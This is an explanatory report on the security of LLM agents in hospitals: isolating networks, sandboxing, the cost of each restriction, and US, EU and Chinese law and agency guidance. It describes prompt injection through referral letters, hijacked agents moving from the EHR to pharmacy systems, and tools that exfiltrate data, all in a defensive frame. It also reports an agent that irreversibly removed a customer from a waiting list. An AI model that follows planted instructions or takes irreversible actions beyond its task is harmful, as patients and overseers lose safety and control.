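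The server has three network zones. One accepts connections from the hospital's internal network. The second holds the chat program and the model and has no route to any other network. The third is for exceptions, such as checking staff logins against the hospital's directory, and each exception allows a connection to a fixed internal address.

Automated tests try to reach public websites from inside the containers, compare the firewall's rules with the approved ones and check which machines can connect to the service. They also confirm that the system shuts its containers down if a forbidden outside connection becomes possible. The system passed every test. Administrators can rerun the tests after each update, since a small configuration change can silently reopen a connection.

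For one week in July 2025, 22 radiologists used the service for tasks such as correcting and translating reports. Monitoring detected no outside connections, but this is weak evidence that the service can resist attack, since nobody was attacking it and the busiest hour had only 40 requests. The tests provide better evidence, but they cover only known routes and came from the team that built the system. The hospital's information security officer also required a live audit before approving the system.

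The pilot used a chat system rather than an agent. Radiologists chose what text to give the model, and the model returned text. Instructions planted in a report could have distorted a summary, but they couldn't have made the model open another patient's file.

Nowak and colleagues suggest that the same isolation could protect agents in future. They argue that an agent limited to the hospital's own clinical databases works with "trusted data" and is therefore harder for outsiders to hijack through prompt injection. This is partly right, because an agent that can't browse the web avoids a large source of hostile text. But a hospital's databases also contain many referral letters and other documents from outside. An agent should treat the contents of these documents as outside text, even when they are stored in the EHR.

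They also point out that the firewall would block outbound traffic if an agent malfunctioned. That would stop data from leaving directly, but an agent with clinical tools could still change an order or read thousands of records. The present chat service has few connections to other hospital systems, so an intruder would find it hard to reach them. An agent would need a new exception for the EHR, another for the imaging archive and so on, and each would open another system to the intruder. Even the existing exception leads to the staff directory, which could tell an intruder a lot about users and machines if the login account can search it.

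### Whether local deployment is safer

The systems in Bonn and Hokkaido both run their models locally, which keeps patient data from an outside provider and lets the server work without an internet connection. With a remote model, the hospital has to allow connections to at least one outside destination. An intruder with an account at the same provider might be able to send stolen data through that connection, unless a proxy ensures that every request uses the hospital's own account.

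Most of the protection comes from isolation, however, and local deployment doesn't provide that automatically. Nowak and colleagues warn that running a model on local hardware does not guarantee security, because the surrounding software may contain flaws, malicious components or configuration mistakes. An intruder could do much less with a sandboxed agent that has five fixed tools and a remote model than with an unrestricted OpenClaw agent that has a local one.

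Local deployment is therefore mainly a privacy decision. It also makes strict egress control easier, but a hospital that chooses it for that reason should check that outside connections are closed.

### What each restriction costs

These restrictions add little computing time. Maiti estimates that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slows file reading by 20 to 40%, while a reply from the model takes at least half a second. The bigger drawback for hospitals is that a restricted agent can no longer do some of its work.

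| Restriction | Useful work the agent loses | What the hospital can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Repairing the workstation or using programs installed on it | Put common tools and file converters in the sandbox |
| Credential proxy | Using any system that the proxy doesn't support | Add systems one at a time |
| Egress control | Looking up new guidance or contacting an outside clinic | Keep local copies and a list of approved clinics |
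| Segmentation | Tracing a missing result across several departments' systems | Fetch the result through one approved service |
| Fixed tools | Handling unusual requests that nobody planned for | Review and add tools as needs arise |
| Human approval | Finishing work at night with nobody available | Prepare drafts for the morning |
| Content labels | Acting on genuine requests in letters | Show the request to a clerk |

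The Hokkaido system gives some idea of what an agent gains from running code. Enda and colleagues asked it 180 questions about hospital documents and guidelines. It answered 97.2% correctly with search tools and a sandbox, and 94.6% with the search tools alone. The loss was concentrated in questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every diagnosis group with a hospital stay above a certain length, where accuracy fell from 87.8% to 74.4%. Removing code altogether would therefore harm some tasks considerably and most others very little. The sandbox let the agent run code without general network access, but the developers had to install all the necessary software in advance because the agent can't download more.

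Approving each action takes too much staff time when an agent acts often. In the surgical design by Pylarinou and colleagues, ten patients are expected to generate about two monitoring requests a minute, and writing an observation to the record always requires a clinician's signature. If each request led to one observation, staff would have to sign about 120 an hour. In one of the paper's examples, the agent completes 48 routine monitoring cycles without consulting anyone, which suggests that the designers did not expect clinicians to sign them all. A practical system would probably let the agent record routine readings in a separate area and require a signature only for changes to treatment.

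An agent that summarises radiology reports loses almost nothing under these restrictions because it needs one source of reports, one place to put drafts and no command line. An agent that handles referrals is much harder to contain because it has to read letters from strangers, look up patient records and send replies outside the hospital. Taking away any of these removes part of its job. The hospital can limit the agent to the record of the patient named in the letter and to clinics already in the hospital's directory, but a clerk would still have to check the replies before they go out. If the clerk has to reread the letter and the record each time, the agent may save little work.

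## What laws and official guidance require

The law requires a minimum level of security, and hospitals can decide how much more of an agent's usefulness to give up for further protection. Most of the binding rules predate LLM agents and apply to them as they do to any other software that handles patient data. The official documents written specifically for agents are mostly nonbinding advice.

### The HIPAA Security Rule

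The main US law on patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. Its Security Rule covers electronic patient information and binds hospitals, health insurers and their business associates, which are outside companies that handle patient data on their behalf. Several of its requirements bear directly on an agent:

| Provision | What the hospital must do | What this means for an agent |
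|---|---|---|
| Access control | Let only people and software programs with approved access rights into systems that hold patient data | Someone has to decide which systems and records the agent may open |
| Unique user identification | Give each user a unique name or number | An agent on a doctor's login blurs who did what |
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in systems that hold or use patient data | Logs have to cover the agent's host as well as the EHR |
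| Transmission security | Guard patient data against unauthorised access while it crosses a network | This includes calls to a remote model |
| Evaluation | Reassess security periodically and when operations change | Installing an agent, or connecting it to another system, is such a change |

The access provision explicitly mentions software programs, so the rule already provides for programs with access rights. The hospital has these duties even if a registrar installed the agent without telling the IT department.

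The HIPAA Security Rule leaves much of the detail to the hospital. It doesn't specify what a log must contain. Encryption in transit is "addressable", so a hospital can decide against it if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable in its case and adopts a suitable alternative where there is one. This flexibility allows a rule from 2003 to cover an agent, but a hospital can also argue that it has audit controls when its log shows only the name of the doctor whose login the agent used.

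### The postponed update and its segmentation requirement

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a proposal for a stricter HIPAA Security Rule on 6 January 2025. It would require encryption, multifactor authentication, network segmentation and annual penetration tests, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* adds that hospitals would have to keep a technology inventory and a network map. For agents, the inventory could matter as much as the segmentation, because a hospital can't put an agent it doesn't know about in its own network zone.

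None of this is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the projected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". HHS could miss the new date too. The EHR Association, a trade body for makers of record systems, still gave July 2027 as the earliest date in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (4 November 2026). The existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. HHS published a final HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026, but it changes the separate Privacy Rule, according to the Michigan Health & Hospital Association's *HIPPA Privacy Rule Changed to Support Coordinated Care*.

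The proposal is meant to prevent break-ins like the one at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical claims. HIPAA Journal reports that the attackers used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal without multifactor authentication and took the data of an estimated 192.7 million Americans. Segmentation would also limit an intruder who entered through an agent. Multifactor authentication would help less, because an agent's tokens work without it.

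### Breach notification

If an intruder uses an agent to open patient records, the hospital must treat the incident as a breach under HIPAA unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. In judging that probability, the hospital must consider what the data were, who obtained them, whether that person viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk.

After a breach, the hospital must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the hospital must also notify HHS within the same period. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also inform the news media there. The period starts when the hospital knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so ignoring alerts doesn't extend the deadline.

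Poor logs make breach notification more expensive, because a hospital that can't tell the intruder's searches from the agent's routine work may have to notify every patient whose record the agent opened since the earliest possible date of the compromise.

A business associate that discovers a breach must notify the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. Sixty days is a long time for an intrusion that can spread in hours. After documenting the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI took about a month to get a notice to the agency's staff, which would fall within the 60-day limit. A hospital can set a shorter deadline in its contract with the business associate.

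### Who signs when the software is a community project

A hospital must have a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles patient data for it. The agreement requires the company to protect the data, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. *OpenClaw and the Automation of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Wang and Kho, 2026) argues that an open-source project with no corporate entity can't sign such an agreement.

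That is correct, but the hospital may not need the project's signature, because the duty to sign depends on who receives patient data. A supplier doesn't become a business associate merely by providing software.

| Arrangement | Who has to sign with the hospital |
|---|---|
| Community software and a local model, both on the hospital's machines | Nobody, if no outside company has access to patient data |
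| Community software on the hospital's machine, with a remote model | The model provider |
| An agent that a vendor hosts | The vendor, which needs agreements with its own subcontractors |
| Any of these, with an outside messaging service that stores patient data | The messaging company as well |

The fully local arrangement needs the least paperwork but leaves the hospital with the most responsibility. No supplier has a contractual duty to fix a flaw or warn the hospital about it, so hospital staff have to follow the project's security announcements. The hospital can pay a company to install and maintain the agent, and that company must sign an agreement if its work gives it access to patient data.

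If an agent's skill sends patient data to the skill author's server, the hospital has disclosed the data to someone it has no agreement with, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### The joint guidance from national cyber agencies

The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, issued on 1 May 2026. The directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

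The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An agent's permissions should cover only the resources, operations and time its task requires, and a central service should check its authorisation at every request. One of the guidance's invented scenarios shows why a single check at start-up isn't enough. An organisation adds an outside scheduling tool to a customer-support agent without reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker compromises the tool, uses authorisations the agent obtained earlier, and moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

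The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also recommend that the organisation keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. To follow this advice, a hospital that runs agents under doctors' logins would have to give each agent its own credentials.

The guidance also recommends gradual adoption. An organisation should start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, add access and autonomy as evaluations justify them, and withdraw both after failures. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

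The guidance consists of recommendations that do not bind hospitals, and it carries a disclaimer that it is general material and not legal advice. A regulator investigating a breach might still use it to judge what a careful organisation would have done.

Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this excludes an agent that summarises radiology reports, because the reports are sensitive. The document also describes controls for high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice after an agent, carrying out a user's request, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

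*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA has since described intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Advance authorisation presumably means deciding beforehand who may cut off a system, which a night duty manager would need to know.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

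The US standards institute NIST started its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026. It aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work together, and fund research on how agents prove their identity. The resulting guidelines are meant to be voluntary.

Work on agent identity has so far produced mainly questions, drafts and blog posts. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked companies how they might identify agents on their networks and how agents differ from other software. In August, NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* drew on the replies. The post warns specifically about agents that run on a local machine under the user's own account, partly because they are hard to include in a central register. It predicts that local agents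 will persist anyway and recommends confining them. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

Two NIST documents from November are also relevant to hospitals. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026) announces plans to update the institute's incident response guidelines and clarify what model developers, deployers and users each have to do after an incident. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December.

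Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence regulators' expectations and procurement standards. A hospital may therefore first encounter them as a clause in a purchasing contract.

### When an agent connects to a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depending on its intended use. An agent that only transfers, stores or displays a patient monitor's readings is generally not a medical device. Software meant to diagnose a patient from those readings, or to change an infusion pump's settings, probably would be.

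Since March 2023, US law has required a manufacturer seeking FDA authorisation for a new internet-capable medical device to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. These duties don't apply to a hospital that connects an agent to a pump it already owns. The FDA doesn't review the combination unless the agent is itself a medical device.

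If a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. For a serious injury, it normally reports to the manufacturer. If a patient died after a hijacked agent changed a pump's dose, the hospital would probably have to report the death.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a hospital agent is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists particular uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare services. An agent that books rooms or files letters would normally fall outside both categories. The Act is therefore narrower than Lee, Wang and Kho suggest when they write that it classifies medical AI as high-risk.

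The provider of a high-risk system must design it to resist outsiders who try to alter its use or output by exploiting its weaknesses. The provider must also build in logging and human oversight. A hospital that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents.

A hospital also becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it uses a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw for a high-risk purpose like triaging emergency patients. The open-source licence doesn't exempt this use.

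As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A hospital should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

Other EU laws cover the hospital's network whether or not its agent is high-risk. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which member states apply through national law, larger hospitals must manage their security risks, give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a hospital must also report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. These deadlines are much shorter than HIPAA's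 60 days.

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law classifies medical information as sensitive. A hospital may use this information only for a specific purpose, where necessary, and with strict protection. These requirements apply to an agent as they do to other software.

Chinese institutions have also issued advice on OpenClaw itself, including the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist for finding risks in OpenClaw and similar agents. The university tells users to keep the Gateway off the campus network, require a login, run the agent under a dedicated account with few permissions, and never use it to store or process sensitive information. The checklist is a notice to the university's own users, not a government or health-sector rule. A hospital that adopted the ban on sensitive information would have to keep OpenClaw away from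 patient records.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

A planted instruction in a referral letter could lead an agent from the EHR through the interface engine to the pharmacy. Technology-neutral rules already cover every system on this route. Under HIPAA, the hospital must limit which programs can access each system, record what they do there and reassess its security when it adds a connection. The joint guidance similarly advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, because AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT.

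Past intrusions support this position. Attackers succeeded in Ireland because alerts were neglected, and at Change Healthcare because a sign-in check was missing. A rule about agents would have fixed neither problem. Detailed rules also take a long time to finalize. HHS proposed its Security Rule update ten months before OpenClaw's release and doesn't expect to finish it until July 2027.

Each system on the route can comply and the agent's movement between them can still go unnoticed, because each log shows only an authorised program at work. The Security Rule doesn't expressly require the hospital to link the pharmacy's log entry to the letter, or to restrict the agent to the records of the patient the letter is about. The joint guidance acknowledges that governance designed for people doesn't always carry over to agents.

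The FDA's rules and the AI Act's classification miss this movement for another reason. Both depend mainly on what the software is for, rather than on the access it would give an intruder. A scheduling agent is still classified as scheduling software under both, even if its credentials also work on the pharmacy system.

There is therefore a good case for some agent-specific requirements, but they don't need a new law. The US banking regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI and agents, with risk tiers and sections on human control and auditability. HHS could similarly issue guidance on the existing Security Rule, stating that an agent needs its own identity, that audit records should follow an agent's task across systems, and that a new skill or connector calls for a fresh evaluation.

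Such guidance would have to be specific. The EHR Association objects that the proposed Security Rule refers to "authoritative sources" for passwords and encryption without naming any. A hospital told to give its agents "appropriate" access would have the same difficulty.
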